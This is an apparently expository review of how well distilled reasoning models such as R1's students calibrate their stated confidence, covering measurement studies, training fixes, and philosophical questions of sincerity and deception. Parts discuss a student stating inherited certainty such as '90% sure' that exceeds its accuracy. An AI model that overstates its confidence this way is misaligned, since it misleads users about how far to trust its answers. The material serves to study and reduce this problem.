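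The figures also give a rough idea of how sure each model was. A model's mean confidence can't be higher than its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence. On SimpleQA, the sum is 62% for R1 and 77% for the student, which was right a quarter as often. On AIME, it is 82% for R1 and 90% for the student. The sum is higher for R1 only on LiveBench.

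R1 is about twenty times larger than this student, which may explain some of its better calibration. But R1 also went through reinforcement learning, and its students did not. Other developers have since given the students that kind of training, which reduced their ECE on all six tests. On LiveBench, one of the retrained models reached an ECE of 0.074, slightly better than R1's. So the students may be less well calibrated partly because they skipped reinforcement learning, which training on R1's text didn't replace.

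### More accurate or less sure?

The student was much better calibrated than its sibling, at least on reasoning. Its ECE on AIME was 0.24, compared with 0.75 for the sibling, almost entirely because it solved far more of the problems. By the same rough calculation, the student's mean confidence was about 90% and the sibling's about 85%. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in self-distillation and attributed the remaining overconfidence to the teacher's privileged context.

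On factual questions, the student was hardly more accurate than its sibling, and its calibration was worse. One reason is that ECE covers only the questions a model attempted, and the sibling declined to answer 2,492 questions while the student declined only 76, in line with the loss of abstention described earlier. But the student's calibration was worse even on the questions both models answered. Each was right about 17% of the time on these, and the ECE was 0.640 for the student and 0.591 for the sibling.

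Yoon and colleagues got the opposite result on factual questions with the same two models. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the student's ECE was 0.042 and its sibling's was 0.129, although their accuracy was almost equal (72.7% and 71.8%). The student's confidence was lower here. The difference in ECE was smaller when they repeated the test on five resampled sets of questions, averaging 0.051 for the student and 0.100 for its sibling.

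Reasoning models were better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in 33 of the preprint's 36 settings, which covered six reasoning models and six sets of questions. This count is better evidence about reasoning than about distillation, since R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is only one of the six models. The count may also be slightly off, because the preprint's tables give two of the other models, QwQ and Qwen3, identical figures throughout, which is probably a copying error. On maths questions from MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a slightly worse ECE than its sibling (0.105 against 0.094), although its Brier score and AUROC were better.

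Much of the disagreement between the two studies seems to come from how they asked for confidence. Zeng and colleagues asked for a number, while Yoon and colleagues offered ten phrases with ranges attached, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead, the student's advantage in ECE over its sibling nearly disappeared, with 0.184 against 0.195 on TriviaQA and 0.380 against 0.374 on NonambigQA. The student's confidence still separated its better answers from its worse ones more reliably than its sibling's did, but its overall confidence came down only with the list of phrases.

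Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. Even with the phrases, the student rarely gave a confidence below 55%. A model like that can be well calibrated on TriviaQA, where it is right 73% of the time, but not on SimpleQA, where it is right 7% of the time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in more recent models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, they sampled ten responses to each of a large set of maths questions from three small models, including Qwen3-8B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and confidence was high even on wrong answers.

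### Removing the second thoughts

Yoon and colleagues also looked into why the student was better calibrated on trivia. They had GPT-4.1 edit the student's reasoning traces, then gave each edited trace back to the student and asked for its answer and confidence. One edit removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". Another removed every alternative and change of mind, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer.

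| Trace given to the student (TriviaQA) | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without words of uncertainty | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and changes of mind | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Without the alternatives, the student was as accurate as before but worse calibrated than its sibling. Its good calibration on these questions therefore depended on what it wrote while considering each one. Removing the words of uncertainty made the student more overconfident but improved its discrimination, because it then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right.

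The student's confidence responds to the considerations in its trace, as it did when the student brought up Pericles. One could object that the third edit gave the student a one-sided argument, which would make anybody surer, but that also supports this point.

The student probably didn't copy this confidence from R1. Yoon and colleagues found that the student rarely assessed its own confidence without prompting, so they had to insert the opening words of such an assessment. Stronger evidence is that ordinary models became better calibrated, with no further training, when the prompt included three of the student's traces as examples. On TriviaQA, the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 0.135 to 0.091, and that of GLM-4-32B fell from 0.150 to 0.029. The student may have inherited mainly a habit of considering alternatives, with better calibration as a by-product.

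More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested R1 and three other leading reasoning models of early 2025, but no distilled students. The models were typically overconfident, and became more so with greater reasoning effort, especially on questions they got wrong. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Yoon and colleagues, who found that calibration improved over the course of a student's normal trace, but that forcing models to continue by adding "Wait" at the end didn't reliably improve it further. Models may benefit from considering a real alternative, but not from adding more arguments for their first answer.

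### Sounding cautious

A student can also learn its teacher's cautious wording without becoming less sure internally. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a model distilled from R1 closely mirrored R1's writing style, while a model trained by reinforcement learning alone wrote more formally and rigidly. R1's traces are full of "wait" and "maybe", so its students' traces are too.

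To find out whether such wording is faithful, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, split traces into steps and had a language model rate how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. They then estimated the model's internal confidence at each step and scored faithfulness as

$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|$$

where D(s) is the decisiveness of step s and C(s) is the internal confidence. A score of 1 means that the two match. For each set of questions they averaged the scores in a way that gives equal weight to every part of the model's confidence range.

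They compared two small instruction-tuned models with versions of the same models trained on R1's traces. On SuperGPQA, the trained version of Llama-3.1-8B sounded much less sure than the original, with decisiveness falling from 0.804 to 0.463. But its internal confidence rose, from 0.739 to 0.787 by a measure that uses only token probabilities and from 0.841 to 0.888 by one that also uses hidden states. The decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B also fell, from 0.959 to 0.584, but its token-based confidence fell somewhat too, from 0.909 to 0.822.

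The caution isn't necessarily empty. Every step is rated, and the rater's instructions give a question as an example of text that should score near zero. A step such as "Wait, is that right?" would presumably score very low, even if it is a routine check and the final answer is firm. The token-based measure has the opposite bias, because it is high when the model predicts the next word with little uncertainty, and a model that has learned R1's style may predict "Wait" that way. Part of the mismatch could therefore come from the student predicting expressions of doubt with high confidence.

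### Similar scores, different behaviour

Gani and colleagues also compared R1 with an 8-billion-parameter student, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Their faithfulness scores were close. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, R1 scored 0.736 and the student 0.785, and on SuperGPQA they scored 0.769 and 0.766. But R1 was less decisive in its wording and less confident internally on both sets, although it was right more often. A model that sounds 0.5 sure and is 0.6 sure internally scores the same as one that sounds 0.8 sure and is 0.9 sure, so a student can match its teacher's faithfulness without matching its caution. (The R1 in this test was a compressed copy, and it may not have been the version that taught the student.)

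On Humanity's Last Exam, the student's decisiveness was 0.68 and its token-based confidence was 0.73, so its wording matched that confidence fairly closely. But it got only 6.3% of the questions right.

The third comparison was with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model built from the same base as the student. Qwen3-8B was very confident internally but much less decisive in its wording, and it scored only 0.546 on Humanity's Last Exam. The student's wording was more decisive and its internal confidence lower, so its wording and confidence matched more closely. Distillation went with more decisive wording here, but with less decisive wording in Llama and Qwen2.5. This is probably because Llama and Qwen2.5 had been ordinary models that wrote short, assertive solutions, while Qwen3-8B already wrote long traces with plenty of hesitation. Qwen3-8B may also be partly distilled, since Qwen's developers use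 the method.

The claim that the student's wording and confidence are "closer together" depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The token-based measure takes the five likeliest next tokens, averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1. Five equally likely tokens give 0.20, while one token at 96% and four at 1% give only 0.46, so the score is not a probability. Gani and colleagues chose 8 to fit the range of values they had seen. If they had divided by 10, the student's confidence on Humanity's Last Exam would have been about 0.6 instead of 0.73, below its decisiveness instead of above it. The Llama finding is safer, because its decisiveness fell while its internal confidence rose, and that would be true with any divisor large enough to keep the scores below the cap.

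The choice of measure also matters. Across individual steps, decisiveness correlated at 0.45 with the token-based measure, 0.21 with the hidden-state measure, and 0.16 with a third measure, which samples ten continuations of a step and counts how many agree with it.

### The comparisons side by side

| The student compared with | Does its confidence match its accuracy better? | Does its wording match its internal confidence better? |
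|---|---|---|
| Its teacher | No. R1 had a lower ECE than two students on all six tests (Zeng and colleagues) | About the same, but the student is surer in both respects (Gani and colleagues) |
| The same model before distillation | Yes in medicine (Jiang and colleagues) | No. On SuperGPQA, faithfulness fell from 0.797 to 0.602 in Llama and from 0.854 to 0.682 in Qwen2.5 (Gani and colleagues) |
| A sibling trained in another way | Mostly yes on reasoning. On facts, it depends on the questions and on how one asks for confidence (Yoon and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues) | Yes against Qwen3-8B, by the token-based measure (Gani and colleagues) |

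Compared column by column, the studies in the table contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Distillation from a reasoning model usually raises accuracy on reasoning problems, which improves calibration because confidence was too high to begin with. It also makes an ordinary model's traces more hesitant, which makes them less faithful if the model's internal confidence doesn't change. Both changes can happen in the same student.

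None of these studies tests a teacher, its student and the student model before distillation on the same questions, so they don't show what the student inherited and what it already had. They also don't show whether the teacher's calibration matters. A student of R1 might be better calibrated than its sibling because R1 is well calibrated, or because training on any long traces in which a model weighs alternatives would have the same effect.

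To test whether students inherit their teachers' calibration, researchers could train copies of one model on traces from two teachers that are equally accurate but differ in calibration. If the students were equally well calibrated, they would not have inherited their teachers' calibration. A third copy, trained on long traces that the model had written itself, would show how much of the improvement requires a teacher. The researchers would also have to compare the students on questions they get right equally often, because otherwise they could mistake a gain in accuracy for a gain in self-knowledge. Yoon and colleagues came close to such a comparison with trivia questions.

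## Can a student be taught a confidence of its own?

If R1's student gets 40% of questions about Athenian magistrates right, it should be 40% confident in those answers, however confident R1 is. Several recent methods train for this by basing the student's confidence on how often it is right, whether it learns its answers from a teacher or from its own best attempts.

The developer compiles a record of how often the student's own answers are correct and trains the student to state its confidence accordingly. This resembles the reductionist demand for independent reasons to think a speaker reliable. The record is independent of the teacher, though not always of testimony. A program can check an answer in mathematics, but an answer key about the council of 500 repeats what historians have written.

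### Overwriting the teacher's confidence

Zhang and colleagues, who showed how a teacher given the worked solution passes its certainty on to the student, propose a fix called calibration-aware on-policy distillation. It works as follows for each training question.

1. The student answers K times without seeing the solution, and a program marks the answers. The share it gets right is its success rate.
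2. The student writes one more response, ending in a confidence figure. The program overwrites that figure with the success rate.
3. The program puts the worked solution in the teacher's prompt and overwrites the confidence figure there too, which is usually 1.0.
4. Training reduces the reverse divergence from student to teacher at every token of the edited response.

Suppose K is 8 and the student gets a chemistry question right three times, a success rate of 0.375. If its next response ends in "Confidence: 0.9", the program replaces both that 0.9 and the 1.0 in the teacher's prompt with 0.375. If the 1.0 stayed in the prompt, the teacher would give 0.375 a low probability and training would push the student away from it. Training on the reasoning tokens barely changes, because the teacher's prompt still includes the solution.

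The student gets the same target whether this particular response is right or wrong. The target is also noisy, since a student whose true success rate is 37.5% gets exactly three out of eight right only 28% of the time. The errors cancel out on average, but a student can learn to reproduce the scatter in its training figures, as we saw with figures copied from a teacher. If it reproduced that scatter exactly on questions like this one, its ECE would be 0.13 even though its mean confidence matched its true success rate.

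Zhang and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 32. With K = 1, every target is 0 or 1, so the student never trains on an intermediate value. Students remained overconfident when K was 4 or less, and raising it above 8 helped little. Accuracy hardly changed. The program also recomputes the success rates during training, because rates measured before distillation would describe a weaker model.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B trained with SDFT and SDPO, the two versions of self-distillation described earlier. It uses the same strict measure of discrimination.

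| Training method | Science: accuracy | Science: ECE | Science: discrimination | Tools: accuracy | Tools: ECE | Tools: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT | 49.1% | 0.486 | 0.387 | 67.6% | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| SDFT with success rates | 50.0% | 0.266 | 0.599 | 70.6% | 0.228 | 0.555 |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 0.157 | 0.571 | 66.2% | 0.298 | 0.504 |
| SDPO with success rates | 80.3% | 0.141 | 0.669 | 70.9% | 0.133 | 0.573 |
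| Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards | 65.8% | 0.143 | 0.546 | 61.9% | 0.175 | 0.556 |

Calibration and discrimination improved in all eight comparisons with ordinary distillation, including those with Olmo 3, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. The students are still far from perfect. The SDFT student with success rates became underconfident overall on science, averaging 38% confidence while getting 50% right. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, had an ECE of 0.027 on the same chemistry questions.

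On science, the method's main advantage over calibration rewards is accuracy. The two had almost the same ECE with Qwen3, and calibration rewards had a slightly lower ECE with Olmo 3 (0.229 against 0.241).

If a program can't mark the answers, researchers can replace the student's success rate with how often its answers agree with an answer the teacher writes while seeing the solution. This substitution raised Qwen3's ECE only slightly, from 0.266 to 0.271 on science and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tools.

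### Does the new confidence carry over?

Zhang and colleagues believe the student learns a general skill of expressing its internal uncertainty as a number. Their results on tasks that differ from the training task only partly support this. When they trained Qwen3 on tools and tested it on chemistry, its ECE was 0.358, much better than the 0.599 for ordinary SDFT, but its discrimination was no better (0.348 against 0.353).

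There was hardly any transfer in the other direction. After training on chemistry, the student averaged 95% confidence on tools and got 65% right. The original model had averaged 97% confidence with the same accuracy. The student seems to have learned to give lower confidence on chemistry, but little about its abilities in general.

The method did better when the student then trained on a second task. Qwen3 trained on tools and then chemistry had an ECE of 0.126 on chemistry, compared with 0.513 for ordinary SDFT. When the order was reversed and the student was tested on tools, the figures were 0.253 and 0.352. For Olmo 3, the figures on tools were much closer, at 0.285 and 0.294, and the student had gone from overconfident to underconfident, averaging 43% confidence while getting 68% right.

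### Counting how often the answers agree

A model's own answers can supply a confidence target for each answer instead of one for each question. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and grouped those with the same meaning. If 80 of the 100 answers are "Cleisthenes", that name gets a raw confidence of 80%, and a rarer answer such as "Solon" gets a lower one.

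They then used the known answers to correct the raw figures. If names that come up 80% of the time are right only 55% of the time, "Cleisthenes" gets 55%. That figure becomes "medium confidence", the third of five phrases. They fine-tuned the model on its own answers with these phrases attached, and it could then state its confidence in a single response, without the sampling.

Discrimination improved in both models and on both sets of questions that Hager and colleagues tested. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.548 when they asked the original model for its confidence. But its accuracy fell from 61.3% to 53.2%, which is more than the "small decrease" they describe. In the other three cases, accuracy fell by between one and four points.

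### Rewarding calibration

Reinforcement learning can train confidence without any target figure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and a confidence q, and gave it the reward

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. With a chance of 0.375, it earns 0.14 on average for stating 0.375 and −0.25 for stating 1.

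A logarithmic score also favours stating the true chance of being right, but it can score a deliberately wrong answer higher than the model's best answer. Under that rule, the model would score −0.29 on average for its best answer with 0.375 confidence, and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages (some of which the researchers had removed), Qwen2.5-7B reached an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was nearly the same. On six other sets of questions, the ECE averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues also tried a short warm-up in which the model learned from R1's written analyses of how far to trust 500 of the model's solutions. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped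 significantly.

Zhang and colleagues argue that calibration rewards greatly reduce accuracy, since their tests on science gave 65.8% with calibration rewards and 74.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Other groups haven't found so large a drop. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the same reward, and its accuracy on five maths tests was 61.0%, against 62.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

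Calibration was the bigger problem for this student of R1. Its expected calibration error was 0.065 on MATH-500, which is fairly easy, but 0.321 on AIME 2025 and 0.562 on graduate science questions. It got 38% of the science questions right, but its mean confidence was about 94%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues, who found that small reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 50%, explain why rewards have trouble changing this. Reinforcement learning can reward only the figures that the model actually writes. If π_i is the probability that it writes figure i, the gradient for that figure's score is

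$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where u_i is the average reward for that figure and J is the average over all figures. If the model writes "0.4" once in a thousand responses, the push towards "0.4" is a thousandth of its advantage in reward. In their tests with Qwen3-8B, calibration rewards lowered the ECE during training without improving discrimination. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

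To fix this, they first fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence figures. Each target is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the mark for that response (1 if right, 0 if wrong). In the example with three right answers out of eight, the right ones would get 0.69 and the wrong ones 0.19, which still averages 0.375. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning from only the right ones.

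Fine-tuning alone lowered the ECE on unfamiliar subjects from 0.469 to 0.255, but it also lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Adding calibration rewards afterwards brought the ECE down to 0.182 and the AUROC up to 0.713, both better than with the rewards alone (0.312 and 0.694).

### Reading confidence from hidden states

Probes often predict a model's correctness better than its stated confidence does, so a probe can serve as the teacher of confidence. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B using 10,000 trivia questions with known answers. It reads the hidden state h after the reasoning and just before the answer, and computes

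$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where w and b are learned and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

The model then wrote new reasoning traces, and a program replaced every confidence figure in them with the probe's score. For example, when asked which British city was the first European City of Culture, the model answered York, with 85% confidence. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the program changed 85 to 66 in both the reasoning and the final answer. Another language model filtered out traces whose wording didn't fit the new figure, such as "definitely true" beside 35%. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on the remaining traces, and the resulting model no longer needed a probe.

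On three other sets of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Fine-tuning on the same kind of traces with their original figures left the ECE at 0.522, so almost all of the drop came from overwriting the figures. Using the average of the probe's scores as the figure for every answer to a question gave a slightly lower ECE of 0.099.

Students trained on the probe's estimates were better calibrated on the other question sets than students trained on the model's actual success rates, which led to an ECE of 0.227. This was despite the success rates being more accurate for the training questions. To find out why, Xi and colleagues combined the two kinds of label. Keeping the probe's ranking of the traces but using the values of the success rates gave an ECE of 0.145. Using the success rates' ranking with the probe's values gave 0.233, so the ranking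 mattered more than the values.

They suggest that the probe's ranking is easier to learn than the success rates. Suppose a model knows one obscure archon and not another, but its hidden states before the two answers look much alike. Its success rates might be 1 and 0, and the student could fit them only by memorising which question is which. The probe would give both about 0.5, and the student could learn to do the same for other obscure archons. This raises a doubt about Zhang and colleagues' use of success rates, but their rates come from the student itself during training, and neither study compares the two methods directly.

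None of the sources of confidence that Xi and colleagues tested could detect the model's consistent mistakes. When the model chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, average confidence stayed between 0.65 and 0.89, with the probe at 0.67. The probe mostly measures which questions the model can answer, and it was poor at telling right from wrong answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65.

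*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027) estimates a model's confidence before it answers. A first probe computes a confidence score from the hidden state after the model has answered, and a second predictor is trained to predict that score from the hidden state before the model starts. The second predictor can then be used without generating an answer, which could help a developer decide which questions to pass to a larger model. But it is separate from the model and needs the hidden states every time, and the model's stated confidence doesn't change.

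On factual questions, the predictor had an ECE of 0.133, compared with 0.161 for a probe trained directly on the early hidden states and 0.104 for the probe that reads after the answer. With 500 training examples, it also improved calibration for all five models on new datasets from the same domain. It failed across domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics. Kale tried seven training set sizes, and the predictor was worse than the direct probe in four of them, with an ECE above 0.5 in every case.

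### Choosing a target

| Method | Source of the confidence | What it needs | Main cost | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration-aware distillation (Zhang and colleagues) | Student's success rate on the question | Checkable answers or a reference answer | Eight answers per question in training, which SDPO already samples | Partial from tools to chemistry, almost none the other way |
| Uncertainty distillation (Hager and colleagues) | Agreement among sampled answers, corrected | Checkable answers | 100 answers per question in training | Main tests used the same datasets as training |
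| Calibration rewards (Damani and colleagues) | Mark for each answer | Checkable answers | Reinforcement learning | Good on six other sets, poor in a student of R1 |
| Probe-guided self-distillation (Xi and colleagues) | Probe's score | Checkable answers and hidden states in training | 20 answers per question and a probe for each model | Good on other factual questions |
| Future confidence distillation (Kale) | Later probe's score | Checkable answers in training, hidden states in training and use | A few hundred marked examples | Within a domain only |

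Every method in the table requires someone to mark the answers to at least some questions. This is easy for trivia and mathematics but much harder for legal advice or a forecast about the next decade, where users may most want to know how sure to be. Confidence learned in one subject also transfers poorly to others, so a developer can't count on training it in mathematics and using it in law.

Probe-guided training looks like the best choice on factual questions for a student that already answers well, if the developer has access to the hidden states. Zhang and colleagues' method fits more naturally when the student is still learning from a privileged teacher, because it changes the confidence the student learns while keeping the teacher's help with the answers. Correcting the teacher's confidence beforehand wouldn't be enough, since even a perfectly calibrated teacher that has the solution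 will be more confident than its student should be.

### Self-knowledge or a better habit?

A student model's confidence can match its accuracy without reflecting any knowledge of its own abilities. If it gives 37.5% confidence on questions it gets right 37.5% of the time, it may have learned only that questions of that kind, such as those about minor magistrates, are hard. An examiner who knew only how often pupils fail a question would likewise give the same estimate for every similar pupil. The student's confidence is self-knowledge only if it depends on what that particular student can answer.

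A standard test is to train two models to predict the first model's results, using the same record of those results. If the first model has access to useful information about its own internal state, it should make better predictions than the second.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that a Qwen and a Llama model were about equally good at predicting which of Qwen's answers were right, and about equally good on Llama's answers too. Qwen2.5-72B even predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did.

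*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the test to a related ability, predicting how a model's behaviour would change if its prompt were different. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned from records of their own behaviour and of the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, although earlier studies of how models respond to hints had mixed results.

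*Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that models often fail on the same questions, so an outsider can do well on this test by using its own difficulty with a question to predict the other model's. A tie between the outsider and the model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge. The most informative questions are those that only one of the two can answer, such as one about an archon whose name the student knows and its teacher doesn't.

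Xi and colleagues' student gives some reason to think a student can be taught a confidence of its own, because its confidence figures come from a probe on the model's own hidden states. But those states may also reflect how obscure a question looks, which someone without access to the model could judge just as well.

A more direct test would teach the student new facts after its confidence training has ended. Researchers could take 200 equally obscure facts that the student hasn't learned, teach it a random 100 without any confidence figures in the text, and then ask about all 200 in new wording. If its confidence rose only on the 100 facts it had been taught, that confidence would reflect the student's own knowledge. If its confidence stayed the same or rose equally on all 200, it would reflect the kind of question. To rule out an effect of familiarity with the subjects, the training text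 should also mention the subjects of the other 100 facts without giving the answers.

A habit of confidence based on a good record can serve users just as well, as long as the student and the questions it gets stay the same. People also judge themselves by their record. Someone who keeps losing quizzes about Athens, for example, stops trusting her answers about it. But a developer who teaches the student new facts has to measure its record again, because its old confidence figures describe a model that knew less.

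## Is a student honest when it repeats its teacher's certainty?

Suppose a student model answers a question about Athens with "Cleisthenes, I'm 90% sure", because its teacher would have written that. Its internal confidence in the name is 60%, and it gets 50% of such questions right. Whether the answer is honest depends on what honesty requires.

One standard is sincerity, or saying what one believes. The student is 60% confident that the answer is Cleisthenes, so it can sincerely offer the name, but saying it is "90% sure" overstates its confidence.

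Another standard is not creating false beliefs in other people. A user who takes the figure at face value will be much too sure of the answer, but one who has learned to discount such figures may end up with about the right view. It also matters whether deception requires intent, because a student that has only picked up a phrase may mislead the user without trying to.

Calibration is the third standard. Here the stated confidence is 40 points above the student's accuracy.

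So "90% sure" does badly by every standard, at least with a trusting user. But the standards differ on what the student should have said instead.

| The student says | Is it sincere? | What would a trusting user get wrong? | Is it calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm 90% sure" | No, 30 points too high | How sure the student is and how likely the answer is | No, 40 points too high |
| "I'm 60% sure" | Yes | How likely the answer is | No, 10 points too high |
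| "I'm 50% sure" | No, 10 points too low | How sure the student is | Yes |

No single figure meets every standard when the student's internal confidence differs from its accuracy. For most users "50%" is the best answer, because they want to know about Athens, not the model. Sincerity alone would be a poor training target, because if distillation raised the student's internal confidence to 90% as well, "90% sure" would become sincere and the user would be just as badly off.

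Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, lists sincerity, non-deception and calibration as separate standards. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes, and never try to create false impressions of itself or the world, even with technically true statements. It should also be calibrated, which here means both basing its confidence on evidence and not conveying more or less confidence than it has. Those two demands conflict for a student that is 60% confident but right 50% of the time, because reporting 50% would convey less confidence than it has.

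The document exempts "performative" assertions, which both sides know don't express the speaker's own view, such as the claims in a persuasive essay that a user has asked for. The exemption wouldn't cover the student's "90% sure". That statement is a little like a performance because it repeats the teacher's certainty, but the user doesn't know the certainty is the teacher's.

### Knowledge too thin to assert

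A speaker who is right and has good reason to be confident may still owe her hearer something more. Jennifer Lackey argues for this with a case called DOCTOR. Matilda is an experienced oncologist whose patient, Derek, has abdominal pain. His scans arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Nancy has time to tell Matilda only the diagnosis, pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer, which is true.

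Lackey thinks Matilda knows the diagnosis, because Nancy is reliable and Matilda has good reason to trust her. But she thinks Matilda shouldn't simply assert it to her patient Derek. An oncologist should be able to at least partly explain or justify a diagnosis, and Matilda can't say how large the tumour is or what the scans showed. Derek could fairly feel "epistemically cheated". Lackey would see nothing wrong with Matilda mentioning the diagnosis to her husband over dinner, so the duty to explain seems to come with the role of expert.

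Anderson (2020), in *Knowledge and Assertion*, replies that Matilda doesn't know the diagnosis, because she can't draw the conclusions from it that someone who knew it could, such as whether Derek needs surgery, and because the credit for getting it right belongs to Nancy. On this view Matilda doesn't know it at dinner either. That seems too strict, since by the same test a schoolchild couldn't learn who created the council of 500 from her teacher.

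Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, accept that Matilda knows, but see nothing wrong with what she tells Derek. They describe a haematologist, Sarah, whose laboratory sends her only the result when a blood test is straightforward and all the data when it isn't. When the result is straightforward, she can surely tell a patient he is anaemic without having checked it. Science depends on this kind of trust. During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, reported a great deal of data he hadn't analysed himself.

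They also argue that Lackey's view leads to an absurd conversation. In this version, Nancy is a fully qualified colleague and the hospital monitors its specialists, so Matilda could know from its records that Nancy is reliable. On Lackey's view, Matilda could then properly say "Nancy knows you have cancer" and "if Nancy knows it, it's true", but not "you have cancer".

Lackey could answer that these statements give Derek different information. He learns from "Nancy knows" who examined the scans and whom to ask, whereas a flat diagnosis from his oncologist suggests that she examined them herself. Whitty's audience presumably realised that he was reporting other people's work, so he gave no such impression. This reply brings Lackey close to Bird and Hills, who think that hearers feel cheated when an expert disappoints expectations that come from their relationship. They still disagree about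 whether expertise alone creates the duty. In *Norms of Assertion*, Carter and Gordon (2011) side with Lackey on the cases and say that Matilda lacks a kind of understanding.

### Is a distilled model in Matilda's position?

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that language models reliably pass on information without having reflective justification for it, meaning access to good reasons why it is true. This would put a distilled medical model in roughly Matilda's position. But the comparison only fits a student that is nearly always right. On most accounts, a student that is right half the time doesn't have even thin knowledge of its answers.

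When Derek asks Matilda about the tumour, she has to admit that she doesn't know, so he finds out that she lacks grounds. A student model, by contrast, will usually write an explanation if a patient asks for one. If the steps in that explanation are as unreliable as those of Jiang and colleagues' medical student, the explanation can hide the model's lack of grounds from the patient.

Bird and Hills's defence of Sarah doesn't easily extend to this student either. Sarah can trust a bare result because her laboratory treats hard cases differently. The student's copied "90% sure" may not distinguish hard cases from easy ones, so a developer would have to build in a rule like the laboratory's.

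### Can a model without beliefs be insincere?

Some critics think a language model can't be sincere or insincere, because it has no beliefs to misreport. If they are right, the first standard doesn't apply to the student, but the others still do. Measuring calibration requires only a set of answers and a way to mark them, and a model can leave a user with a false belief even if it has no beliefs itself.

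Researchers can measure something like sincerity in a student model by comparing its stated confidence with its internal confidence. They don't need to settle whether models have beliefs first, just as a bathroom scale that registers 60 kilos and displays 90 is faulty even though it believes nothing. The measurement is less exact for a model, because different ways of estimating internal confidence can disagree.

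In *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to truth, a fault distinct from both lying and honest error. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* uses politicians to show how it differs from lying. Politicians who lie want us to believe something they know is false, while those who bullshit may not know whether it is true and just want to seem competent.

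In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply this to language models generally. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which aims to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which is merely indifferent to truth, and argue that models clearly produce at least one kind. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) agrees that models can bullshit, by answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but thinks suitable guardrails can prevent it.

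Fisher's view fits distillation better. The distillation loss has no term for truth, so the training is indifferent to truth, but the trained student's statements may not be. If a developer trains the student's confidence on the student's own success rate, its "90% sure" will depend on how often it is right. A student that has only learned when its teacher says "90% sure" is closer to the description in *The Polite Liar* (2025), which argues that language models sound sincere without being constrained by truth.

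### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea into a number. They take the probability p that a model internally gives to a statement, and its explicit claim y, which is 1 if it says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where r is the correlation between the two over many statements. An index near 0 means that the claims follow the internal probabilities, or systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would. An index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated.

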